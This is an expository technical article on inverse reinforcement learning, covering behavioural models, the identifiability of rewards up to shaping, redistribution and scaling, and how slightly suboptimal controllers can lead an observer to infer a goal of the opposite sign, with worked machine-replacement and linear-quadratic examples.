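# Inferring a goal from nearly optimal behaviour: why reward inference can go wrong and what can be guaranteed

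## Policies, rewards and the problem of working backwards

Reward inference means estimating a controller's goal from its behaviour. A controller here is anything that chooses actions by a rule, such as an autopilot, a commuter or a firm deciding when to replace its machines. An observer sees what the controller does in each situation, assumes that its choices serve some numerical objective, and works backwards to that objective. Engineers call this inverse optimal control, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Economists do much the same when they estimate dynamic discrete choice models. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes the use of IRL in Google Maps as the largest published application. Barnes and colleagues estimated Google Maps travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using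 a function with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Inferring an objective from behaviour is hard because many objectives can produce the same behaviour. Real controllers are also rarely perfectly optimal, so the observer must also guess how the objective and the behaviour are connected.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law $P(s'\mid s,a)$ (the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$), a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the controller aims to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards.

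In this example, a machine is either good or worn. At each step, its manager can run it or replace its main part. The discount factor is one half.

| State | Action | Reward now | Next state | Optimal action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 3 | Good or worn, 50% each | 4 |
| Good | Replace | −2 | Good | 0 |
| Worn | Run | −1 | Worn | −1 |
| Worn | Replace | −2 | Good | 0 |

The last column follows from the other columns. The value $V^*(s)$ of a state is the best expected discounted sum the manager can get from there, and the action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the manager must take action $a$ first:

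$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Here a good machine has value 4 and a worn one has value 0. Replacing a worn part gives an immediate reward of −2 and leads to a good machine, so its action value is −2 + ½ × 4 = 0. Running the worn machine gives an immediate reward of −1 but leaves it worn, so its action value is −1 + ½ × 0 = −1. The best policy is therefore to run a good machine and replace a worn part, even though replacement has the lower immediate reward.

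Computing a policy from a reward in this way is the forward problem. The equations above have exactly one solution for the values, because applying them repeatedly to any initial guess shrinks the error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size on each pass.

In the inverse problem, an observer starts from the policy. He sees the manager run good machines and replace worn parts, knows the transition law, and wants to infer the four rewards. He can't tell from the replacements alone whether the manager likes replacing parts or dislikes it but likes what comes afterwards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe separating immediate rewards from future ones as the fundamental challenge of the field.

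### Three models of how behaviour follows from reward

To work backwards, the observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the policy came from the reward. Most IRL algorithms use one of the three behavioural models that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats as standard.

Under **exact optimality**, the controller takes only actions with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$. This is the simplest model, but it is brittle. If the manager runs a worn machine even once, that observation has probability zero under the true rewards in the table, so the observer has to reject them.

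**Boltzmann rationality.** Every action has some probability, and better actions have more:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

The number $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. When it is near zero, the choice is close to a coin toss, and when it is large, the choice is close to optimal. The manager replaces a worn part 73.1 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99.3 percent of the time with $\beta = 5$.

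**Maximum causal entropy.** The controller maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is the entropy of the action choice, written $H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$: the average of $\log(1/\pi(a\mid s))$ over the actions, each weighted by its own probability. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\right],$$

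where the weight $\alpha$ is the temperature. The policy that maximises it, the soft-optimal policy, has the same exponential shape as the Boltzmann one, but with "soft" action values in place of $Q^*$:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q_\alpha(s,a')/\alpha)}, \qquad Q_\alpha(s,a) = r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\alpha(s'),$$

with $V_\alpha(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a\exp(Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha)$, a smoothed version of the maximum.

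The two noisy models have similar formulas but value the future differently. A Boltzmann-rational manager acts with some randomness now but values the future as if she will act perfectly from the next step on. A soft-optimal manager's values include her later randomness and the bonus for it. At temperature 1, the soft-optimal manager replaces a worn part 70.4 percent of the time, compared with 73.1 percent for the Boltzmann-rational manager. She replaces it less often because her choice is closer to even when the machine is worn, which makes the bonus larger in that state and staying there a little less bad.

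*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) treats the entropy bonus as a way to handle mistakes. The bonus lets the observer read suboptimal actions as random errors, so no set of demonstrations is impossible under the model. Skalse and Abate explain why an agent with limited abilities might maximise entropy, using the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with connections. A perfect planner might take the faster route, but a traveller who could miss a connection has reason to prefer the direct train, which is more tolerant of errors.

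Economists derived the same formula from a model in which the person always takes the best action. Each action also carries a private payoff, redrawn every period, that the observer cannot see. If these payoffs follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel (or type 1 extreme value) distribution, the choices look random to the observer and follow the soft-optimal formula. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give the same policy and the same distribution of observed trajectories when the private payoffs have mean zero and unit scale and the soft-optimal model has temperature 1. An observer who sees only states and actions therefore cannot tell whether a manager who runs a worn machine three times in ten is making mistakes or had a good reason on those days, so calling the manager "nearly optimal" is partly an interpretation.

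### Copying a controller and learning what it is after

How accurate the inferred reward has to be depends on what the observer wants it for.

One use of an inferred reward is to imitate the expert in the same environment. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) considered tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify how to trade off speed, comfort and safety. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The expected discounted reward is then the same weighted sum of the expected discounted feature totals, so a learner that matches the expert's totals gets the same expected discounted reward, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward.

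Any reward that reproduces the policy is enough for imitation, even a very uninformative one. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. For the soft-optimal manager, this gives −0.35 for replacing a worn part and −1.22 for running the worn machine. The soft value of both states is then zero, so planning ahead makes no difference, and the resulting soft-optimal policy matches the observed one exactly. But these rewards rank the two actions in the wrong order, since the true immediate reward is lower for replacing (−2) than for running (−1).

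The reversal is harmless until the problem changes. Suppose the supplier can now deliver only used parts, so a worn machine stays worn even after the part is replaced. Running then has the higher true reward and leads to the same state as replacing, so the soft-optimal manager replaces the part only 27 percent of the time. The prediction from the log-probability reward is still 70 percent. A controller that optimised this reward exactly would replace the part at every step and get a total discounted true reward of −4, compared with −2 for the best policy.

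The second use is to learn what the controller is trying to achieve, or how it would act in a different environment, and this requires the reward itself to be right. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard motivation that a reward can in principle transfer to new dynamics, whereas a copied policy is tied to the dynamics it came from. Cao and colleagues trace the concern to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change how they make decisions when the rules they live under change, so a model fitted to their old behaviour fails when a government changes those rules.

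Rawat and Rust give an example where the difference matters for policy. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has changed little, so past behaviour alone provides almost no evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the fuel tax could increase most citizens' welfare and total car-tax revenue while cutting carbon dioxide emissions. A reward that merely reproduced choices under the existing tax would not have justified these conclusions.

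### Identifiability and estimation error

An inferred reward can be wrong either because the observer has too little data or because no amount of data would have been enough. The theory treats these two failures separately.

For a fixed behavioural model, transition law and discount factor, every reward function leads to a policy (or, under exact optimality, to a set of optimal policies). The reward is identifiable if perfect knowledge of the policy leaves only one candidate. If several rewards lead to the same policy, they form the feasible reward set, and an observer can at best identify the reward up to a class, a set whose members differ only by specified transformations. One such transformation is potential shaping, which adds a reward for entering a state and subtracts the discounted equivalent for leaving it.

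The machine example has four unknown rewards, but the soft-optimal policy has only two free numbers, the probability of replacing the machine when it is good and the probability of replacing it when it is worn, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. Two numbers cannot determine four, even if the temperature is known. Kang stresses that this is a property of the model rather than of any particular estimator, so a better algorithm would not help. Determining the rewards requires more structure, such as observations from a second environment or a known reward for one of the actions.

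Cao and colleagues begin by separating out estimation error, which is ordinary statistical error. If we count how often the controller takes each action in each state, the observed frequencies converge to the policy as the number of visits grows. After 100 visits to the worn state, the observed replacement rate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and after 10,000 visits, about half a point. More visits reduce this error but do not supply the two missing numbers.

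Even an identifiable reward can be hard to estimate. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the reward enters only implicitly, through the equations for the soft values, so one has to control how errors in the estimated policy carry over into the reward. Rare actions are an obvious problem. The soft-optimal manager replaces the part of a good machine 1.7 percent of the time, so there is an 18 percent chance of never seeing her do it in 100 independent visits. The observed frequency is then zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity.

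### Where the problem came from

Control theorists posed the inverse problem first. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which criterion functions lead to a given optimal policy under given constraints, and found ways to solve some simple cases. A year later, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked for all the cost functions under which a given control law is optimal. He gave a full analysis for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs. A stable control law is optimal for some such cost if and only if its "return difference", which is one plus the gain around the feedback loop, has absolute value at least one at every frequency. Some stable controllers therefore optimise no cost in this class, so the inverse problem may have no solution when the class of costs is restricted.

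In econometrics, Daniel McFadden had modelled one-off choices with hidden payoffs in 1973, and John Rust extended the approach to sequences of choices in 1987. Rust applied it to the replacement of bus engines, and the machine above is a simplified version of that problem. Hotz and Miller (1993) found a way to estimate rewards without re-solving the whole decision problem for each candidate, and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) worked out which rewards cannot be told apart by observing choices.

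Machine learning researchers took up the question separately. Stuart Russell raised it in a three-page extended abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) then gave a characterisation of the rewards that make a given policy optimal and three algorithms for choosing among them. Ng and Russell identified degeneracy as a key issue in every case, meaning that a large set of rewards fits the observed policy. They addressed it by picking the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies. They rightly presented this as a heuristic, because nothing in the behaviour itself favours that reward over the others in the set.

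## What a perfectly optimal controller leaves undetermined

Many rewards fit the controller's policy even if the observer knows that policy exactly, knows the transition law and the discount factor, and has the right behavioural model. How many depends on whether the controller always takes the best action or sometimes takes worse ones.

### When the controller takes only the best actions

A constant reward fits every policy, because all policies are optimal when every action earns the same reward everywhere. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that observing the controller in more environments never rules this reward out. A controller that is indifferent between all actions may happen to act exactly like one with real preferences, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would misjudge some controllers that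 do have preferences.

Cao and colleagues mention another uninformative solution, which gives a positive reward for the observed action and zero for any other. If the positive reward is the same in every state, following the observed policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so the policy is optimal under any transition law.

Ng and Russell described the whole set of solutions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In the simplest case the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ the matrix under the observed policy. The value of following the policy satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, which gives $V = (I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. The action doesn't affect the reward of the current state, so the observed action is a best one exactly when it leads to at least as much expected value as every alternative.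 The policy is therefore optimal if and only if

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where the inequality has to hold in every state. Since the observer knows both matrices, this is just a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. Amin and Singh add a lower and an upper bound on each reward, which makes the feasible set a convex polytope (a region with flat sides).

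A small environment shows how little the inequalities can constrain the reward. It has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. The action "stay" keeps the controller where it is, and "switch" moves it to the other state. Suppose the controller switches in A and stays in B. Then $V(B) = 10R(B)$ and $V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B)$, and the inequalities for both states reduce to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. The observer learns that B's reward is at least as high as A's, but not by how much they differ. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, half of all possible reward pairs satisfy this inequality.

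Ng and Russell's tie-breaking rule picks one of them. In its first version, which Martin summarises in his lecture slides, the observer chooses the reward that maximises the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. Here that difference is 0.9 times $R(B) - R(A)$ in both states, so the rule always returns $R(A) = 0$ and $R(B) = 1$. If the true rewards were 0.5 and 0.6, it would exaggerate the difference between them tenfold. The rule does exclude the constant reward, which gives both actions the same value. But the size of the difference it returns depends entirely on the bounds placed on the rewards. Without them, the observer could increase the gap indefinitely by scaling up the rewards.

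The ambiguity is larger when rewards depend on actions as well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the rewards that share a given set of optimal actions. To build one, choose any number $\psi(s)$ for each state to serve as its value, and then choose rewards such that

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\psi(s') \le \psi(s),$$

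with equality for the optimal actions and strict inequality for the rest. Every reward with those optimal actions arises in this way.

In the previous section's example, the manager runs the machine when it is good and replaces its part when it is worn. Even if an observer is told the true values of the two states, 4 for good and 0 for worn, he can work out the rewards of only the two actions he sees. These are 3 for running a good machine and −2 for replacing the part of a worn one. He can infer only upper limits for the other two rewards, which must be below 2 for replacing the part of a good machine and below 0 for running a worn one. The true rewards are −2 and −1, but −1,000 for either would fit the manager's behaviour just as well.

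The rewards left undetermined matter when we compare policies other than the best one. Suppose we raise the reward for replacing the part of a good machine from −2 to 1.9. The best policy and its value stay the same. Starting from a good machine, a manager who always runs it gets 3.33 under either reward. A manager who always replaces the part gets −4 under the true reward and 3.8 under the altered one, so the altered reward reverses the ranking of these two bad policies.

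Skalse (2025) proves in his doctoral thesis that, unless the environment has a single state and only two actions, knowing all the optimal actions does not in general determine how the reward ranks policies. He shows this by counting. With two states and two actions, there are only nine ways to assign optimal actions to the states, but rewards can rank the policies in infinitely many ways.

### When every action has some probability

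A soft-optimal controller gives the observer more to work with. Its policy satisfies $\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\big((Q_\alpha(s,a)-V_\alpha(s))/\alpha\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. Taking logarithms and writing out the soft action value gives

$$\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\alpha(s') - V_\alpha(s).$$

If the temperature is known, the observer knows the left-hand side for every action, including the bad ones. If he also knew the soft values, he could read off every reward. The main theorem of Cao and colleagues says that the policy contains no information about those values. Take any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward has $v$ as its soft value function and the observed policy as its soft-optimal policy:

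$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

There can't be more than one such reward, because the formula is the previous equation rearranged. It remains to check that this reward really does produce the policy. If we use $v$ for the value of the next state, the soft action value is $r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$, which equals $\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s)$. The smoothed maximum of these action values is

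$$\alpha\log\sum_a \exp\!\left(\log\pi(a\mid s) + \frac{v(s)}{\alpha}\right) = v(s) + \alpha\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = v(s),$$

since the probabilities sum to one. So $v$ solves the equation for the soft values.

The function $v$ is also the only solution. Kang shows that applying the equations for the soft values, like applying the ordinary ones, shrinks the difference between any two candidates to at most $\gamma$ times its size, so there can't be two solutions. So $v$ is the soft value function, and the formula for the policy gives back $\pi$.

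Counting parameters leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy supplies $k-1$ independent numbers per state, or $n(k-1)$ in total, which leaves one free number per state. With 100 states and five actions, for example, the policy fixes 400 of the 500 degrees of freedom and leaves 100 free. Cao and colleagues show that adding a sufficiently different second environment can determine the rewards up to a constant.

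If the controller in the two-state environment has temperature 1 and chooses between staying and switching with equal probability, the logarithm of each action's probability is about −0.69. The table gives the rewards for three choices of $v$, all with $v(A) = 0$.

| State and action | $v(B) = 0$ | $v(B) = 10$ | $v(B) = -10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| A, switch | −0.69 | −9.69 | 8.31 |
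| B, stay | −0.69 | 0.31 | −1.69 |
| B, switch | −0.69 | 9.31 | −10.69 |

Under the first reward, the controller is indifferent to what happens. The second looks like a strong aversion to entering B and a strong liking for leaving it, and the third looks like the opposite. Yet the controller behaves the same way under all three, choosing between staying and switching with equal probability. With $v(B) = 10$, the soft action values in A are −0.69 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.69 for staying and −9.69 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.69 for switching. In B, they are 0.31 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.31 for staying and 9.31 + 0.9 × 0 = 9.31 for switching. The two actions tie in each state, so the controller picks each half the time. The smoothed maximum adds 0.69 to the tied value in each state, which gives back the state values of 0 for A and 10 for B.

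Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the log-probability reward, with which a controller can reproduce the policy without planning ahead. According to Cao and colleagues, many maximum-entropy methods implicitly make an equivalent choice by assuming that an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which in effect treats the controller as short-sighted.

### Three changes that are hard to detect

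The rewards in the table differ by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 as a way of speeding up learning without changing what is optimal. For this it helps to let the reward depend on the next state too. Choose a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, for each state, and replace the reward by

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The controller receives $\gamma\Phi(s')$ for entering a state $s'$ and loses $\Phi(s')$ when it leaves one step later. Discounted by one step, that loss is $\gamma\Phi(s')$, so the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory, only the loss for leaving the starting state $s_0$ remains, so the discounted total changes by exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$. The controller's actions don't affect $s_0$, so the same actions remain optimal.

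The same argument applies to a noisy controller. Shaping shifts all the scores in a state by the same amount, and the choice probabilities depend only on differences between scores (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, 2025). Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is shaping with a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state.

In the table, the second reward is the first one shaped with $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = -10$. Under the first reward, every policy has a discounted total of −6.93. Under the second, every policy gets −6.93 when it starts in A and 3.07 when it starts in B. So the large rewards and penalties in the second column don't make any policy better than another.

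More generally, any two choices of $v$ in the theorem give rewards that differ by shaping, once we average over next states. So when the reward depends only on the state and action, shaping is the only ambiguity for a soft-optimal controller. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for finite-horizon problems with much more general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. There the observer also can't detect changes to the reward in situations that the observed policy reaches with probability zero.

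**Redistribution over next states** becomes possible when the reward depends on where the action leads. A controller chooses an action before its result occurs, so only the average reward affects the choice. The observer can therefore raise the reward for one result and lower it for another, as long as the average stays the same. For example, running the good machine might give a reward of 3 whatever happens, or 103 if the machine stays good and −97 if it wears out. Each result has probability one half, so the average is 3 in both cases. Rewards for impossible transitions can be anything.

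Redistribution is harmless while the transition probabilities stay fixed, but it can matter when they change. Suppose a better part keeps the machine good 90 percent of the time. The average reward for running it is now 3 under the first version and 83 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result: for every state and action whose next-state probabilities have changed, any average reward in the new environment is consistent with some reward function that was indistinguishable from the true one in the old environment. This depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the observer has good grounds for ruling that out, redistribution no longer creates ambiguity.

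Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Amin and Singh compare it to a change of units, like counting in cents instead of dollars. It never changes which actions are best, so nobody can detect it by watching an exactly optimal controller. But it does change how often a noisy controller errs. A Boltzmann-rational manager with $\beta = 1$ replaces a worn part 73.1 percent of the time under the true rewards, and 88.1 percent of the time if we double them. An observer can detect the doubling if they know $\beta$, but not otherwise, because doubling the rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves the policy unchanged. Doubling a soft-optimal manager's rewards and temperature together also leaves her policy unchanged.

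Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, in a given environment, if and only if they differ by a combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected total is a weighted sum of rewards, with each transition's reward weighted by the expected discounted number of times the policy makes that transition. Because the total is linear in these weights, two rewards can rank policies the same way only if the total under one is a positive multiple of the total under the other, plus a constant. Scaling accounts for the multiple and shaping for the constant. Any remaining difference must leave every policy's total unchanged, and counting dimensions shows that only redistribution and shaping with an average starting potential of zero can do that.

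The table compares the three behavioural models. We assume that the observer knows the environment and, for the noisy models, the temperature.

| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward he can't detect | Does it settle the ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| All optimal actions in each state | Shaping, redistribution, scaling, and changes to the rewards of worse actions that keep them worse | No, except in very small or special cases |
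| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| A soft-optimal policy | Shaping and redistribution | Yes |

The first row relies on the generous assumption that the observer sees every optimal action. When two actions are both optimal, the controller may use only one, and the observer can't distinguish the unused one from a bad action. Skalse shows in his thesis that an observer who sees only some of the optimal actions may be unable to work out even the full set of optimal policies.

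In the last two rows, every reward in the remaining set ranks policies as the true reward does in the environment where the observer watched the controller. The observer can therefore use any of them there, but this guarantee does not extend to other environments. Estimation methods usually pick one by convention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* imposes a normalisation that singles out one member of the set, while *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* estimates the least-squares member. Such a convention gives the estimator a definite target, but it is not evidence of which reward the controller has.

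### Why mistakes are informative

An observer learns more from a controller that makes mistakes, because how often it makes a mistake depends on how much worse that mistake is than the best action. If an optimal manager always replaces worn parts, we learn only that running a worn machine is worse, not by how much. If a Boltzmann-rational manager with $\beta = 1$ replaces them 73.1 percent of the time, the odds of replacement are $e$ to 1, so running the worn machine is worse by one unit. Measuring these frequencies in every state gives the difference in value between each action and the best one, and Skalse and colleagues show that these differences determine the reward up to shaping and redistribution.

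Skalse and colleagues find the same effect when people compare pairs of trajectories. Perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order of the trajectories, while Boltzmann-noisy ones also reveal how much better one is than another, so in theory the noisy data are less ambiguous. They stress that this relies on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise don't provide this information. The inferred difference also depends on $\beta$. If the manager who replaces parts 73.1 percent of the time has $\beta = 5$, running the worn machine is only 0.2 units worse for her than replacing the part.

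An observer usually has to infer the policy from trajectories, so it also matters which states the controller visits. A noisy controller tries every action and eventually visits every state it can reach, so the observer lacks information only about the rewards of unreachable transitions. An optimal controller may never visit large parts of its environment. If it starts in B and always stays there, the observer never sees what it would do in A. The rewards in A can then be almost anything, as long as they aren't high enough to make the controller leave B.

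In practice, the advantage of noise shrinks as the controller gets better. With $\beta = 20$, a Boltzmann-rational manager runs a worn machine about once in 500 million decisions. The theorem still applies to her policy, since every action has positive probability. But an observer with a realistic amount of data would never see the mistake, so he would know little more about how much reward it loses than if she were perfect.

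## How a nearly optimal controller can point to the opposite goal

The observer's behavioural model allows for the mistakes of a soft-optimal controller. Now suppose the controller deviates slightly from the optimum in a way the model does not allow for, and the observer treats it as exactly optimal. He can then infer a goal far from the true one, even if the controller's costs are almost minimal and the problem has only one state variable, a known environment and a single number to infer. In the main example below, a controller whose costs are 0.06 percent above the minimum is exactly optimal for a goal with the opposite sign.

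### What "nearly optimal" can mean

A controller can be "nearly optimal" in several senses. It can have a small value loss, meaning that its expected reward is only slightly below that of the best policy. Its actions can be close to the best policy's. It can be the best controller within a restricted class, such as heaters with only two settings, or it can plan perfectly but look only a few steps ahead. Restrictions and short horizons explain where errors come from, but they don't limit how large the errors can be. For example, a planner that looks one step ahead can solve its one-step problem exactly and still perform terribly in the long run.

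Closeness in actions does limit the value loss. The standard tool is the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces back to work by Ronald Howard in 1960. For a task of $H$ steps, it implies

$$V^* - V^\pi = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_s d^\pi_h(s)\sum_a\big(\pi^*_h(a\mid s)-\pi_h(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^*_h(s,a),$$

where $d^\pi_h(s)$ is the probability that the controller is in state $s$ at step $h$. The inner sum is the loss from choosing badly in one state and acting perfectly afterwards. If the controller shifts at most a fraction $\delta$ of its probability to worse actions, and no action is worse than the best by more than $\Delta$, it loses at most $\delta\Delta$ per step.

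The guarantee is weaker if we check closeness only in the states that the expert visits. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) measures closeness by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the divergence is at most $\epsilon$ and rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size, an imitator's value loss is at most $2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The factor $1-\gamma$ is squared because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states, where the imitator makes more mistakes. The paper shows that this dependence on the horizon is unavoidable in the worst case.

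The converse is false, because a small value loss allows large changes in actions. Take the machine from the earlier sections, but let running it when worn give a reward of −0.01 instead of −1. Replacing the worn part is still optimal. A manager who never replaces it loses 0.01 per step in the worn state, or 0.02 in discounted total. Starting from a good machine, she loses less than 0.2 percent of the best value. Yet in the worn state she always does the opposite of the best policy, and an observer who assumes exact optimality will conclude that she prefers running worn machines. The lemma also weights each state by how often the controller visits it, so even a large mistake adds little to the loss if the controller rarely visits the state where it occurs.

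### A one-dimensional example

When actions vary continuously, a small value loss can still go with a large error in the inferred goal. The standard test case in control theory is the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), in which the next state is a linear function of the present state and control, and the cost is quadratic. Consider

$$x' = 2x + u, \qquad \text{cost per step} = q x^2 + u^2.$$

Here $x$ is the distance from a target at zero, $x'$ is its next value, and $u$ is the control. Without control, the distance doubles at every step. The weight $q$ sets the penalty for being away from the target, relative to the penalty for control effort. There is no discounting. The controller uses the rule $u=-kx$, where $k$ is its gain, so $x'=cx$ with $c=2-k$. The observer sees $k$ and wants to infer $q$.

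Suppose the lowest possible total cost from $x$ is $px^2$. The best control minimises $qx^2+u^2+p(2x+u)^2$, so setting the derivative to zero gives $u+p(2x+u)=0$. With $u=-kx$, this becomes $k=pc$, or $p=k/c$. The total cost also has to equal this step's cost plus the cost from the next state, which means $p = q+k^2+pc^2$. Substituting $p=k/c$ and using $k+c=2$ gives

$$q = \frac{k(1-2c)}{c}.$$

This is the one-dimensional case of a matrix formula for systems with many state variables, which Geadah, Arbelaiz and colleagues (2025) derive in *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations*.

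Let the true weight be 0.05. The best gain is then 1.508, and the total cost from $x=1$ is 3.066. The table shows what happens if the controller uses a slightly different gain and the observer applies the formula.

| Gain $k$ | Cost above the minimum | Inferred weight $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 0.27% | −0.166 |
| 1.49 | 0.06% | −0.058 |
| 1.50 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1.508 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1.53 | 0.08% | 0.195 |
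| 1.60 | 1.3% | 0.8 |

With a gain of 1.49, the inferred weight is negative, so the inferred goal rewards distance from the target. The controller is optimal for this goal among all controllers that eventually bring $x$ to zero. The goal penalises effort but gives a small reward for staying away from zero in the meantime, so the controller returns $x$ to zero slightly more slowly than the true goal would require. But if we drop the condition that $x$ must end up at zero, the optimal behaviour under the inferred goal is to do nothing and let $x$ grow. This takes no effort and quadruples $x^2$ at every step, so the total reward grows without limit.

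Many methods rule out negative weights. Such a method would return $q=0$ here, because the gain for $q=0$ is 1.5, the closest to 1.49 that a non-negative weight can produce. With $q=0$, the objective puts no weight on $x$. Someone who optimises it without requiring $x$ to reach zero will again do nothing, and $x$ will again grow without bound.

The inferred weight changes sign so easily because the true weight is small and the system is unstable. Under the optimal gain, effort makes up about 98 percent of the total cost, so nearly any controller that brings $x$ to zero at low cost will use a gain near 1.5, whatever its weight on distance. If the true weight were 1 instead of 0.05, the best gain would be 1.618, and the controller's cost would have to be 2.3 percent above the minimum before the inferred weight fell to zero.

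### Why the error follows a square root

The cause of the problem is that value is flat at its maximum. For any gain that brings $x$ to zero, the extra cost from $x=1$ is exactly

$$\frac{(1+p^*)\,(k-k^*)^2}{1-c^2},$$

where $k^*$ is the best gain and $p^*$ is its total cost. The first factor and the square come from the expression that the best control minimises, which is a parabola in $u$ with leading coefficient $1+p^*$. The denominator adds up the losses over all future steps. Halving the error in the gain therefore cuts the extra cost to about a quarter.

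The inferred weight has no such flat spot. Near the best gain, it changes by about 6.3 for each unit of change in $k$, so halving the error in the gain only halves the error in the weight. The same reasoning applies to any policy with a smoothly adjustable parameter $\theta$. If the value loss is about $L = \tfrac12 h(\theta-\theta^*)^2$ and the inferred weight changes by $m$ per unit of $\theta$, then

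$$|\text{error in the inferred weight}| \approx |m|\sqrt{\frac{2L}{h}}.$$

The error in the inferred reward scales as the square root of the controller's value loss, so reducing the loss by a factor of 100 reduces the error only by a factor of 10.

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves the first half of this argument for systems of any dimension. It considers a controller that is given its costs but has to estimate the dynamics from data, and then acts as if the estimates were exact. Once the estimates are good enough, the controller's extra cost is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error. With $N$ samples, the estimation error typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, so the extra cost shrinks like $1/N$. But the error in the controller's gain, and therefore in the weight inferred from it, may shrink only like $1/\sqrt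 N$.

The quadratic rule holds only near the optimum. Mania and colleagues note that a fixed linear controller has finite cost if and only if its closed loop is stable, meaning that the state decays to zero without disturbances. In the example, any gain of 1 or less leaves $x$ at its starting size or lets it grow, so the cost is infinite.

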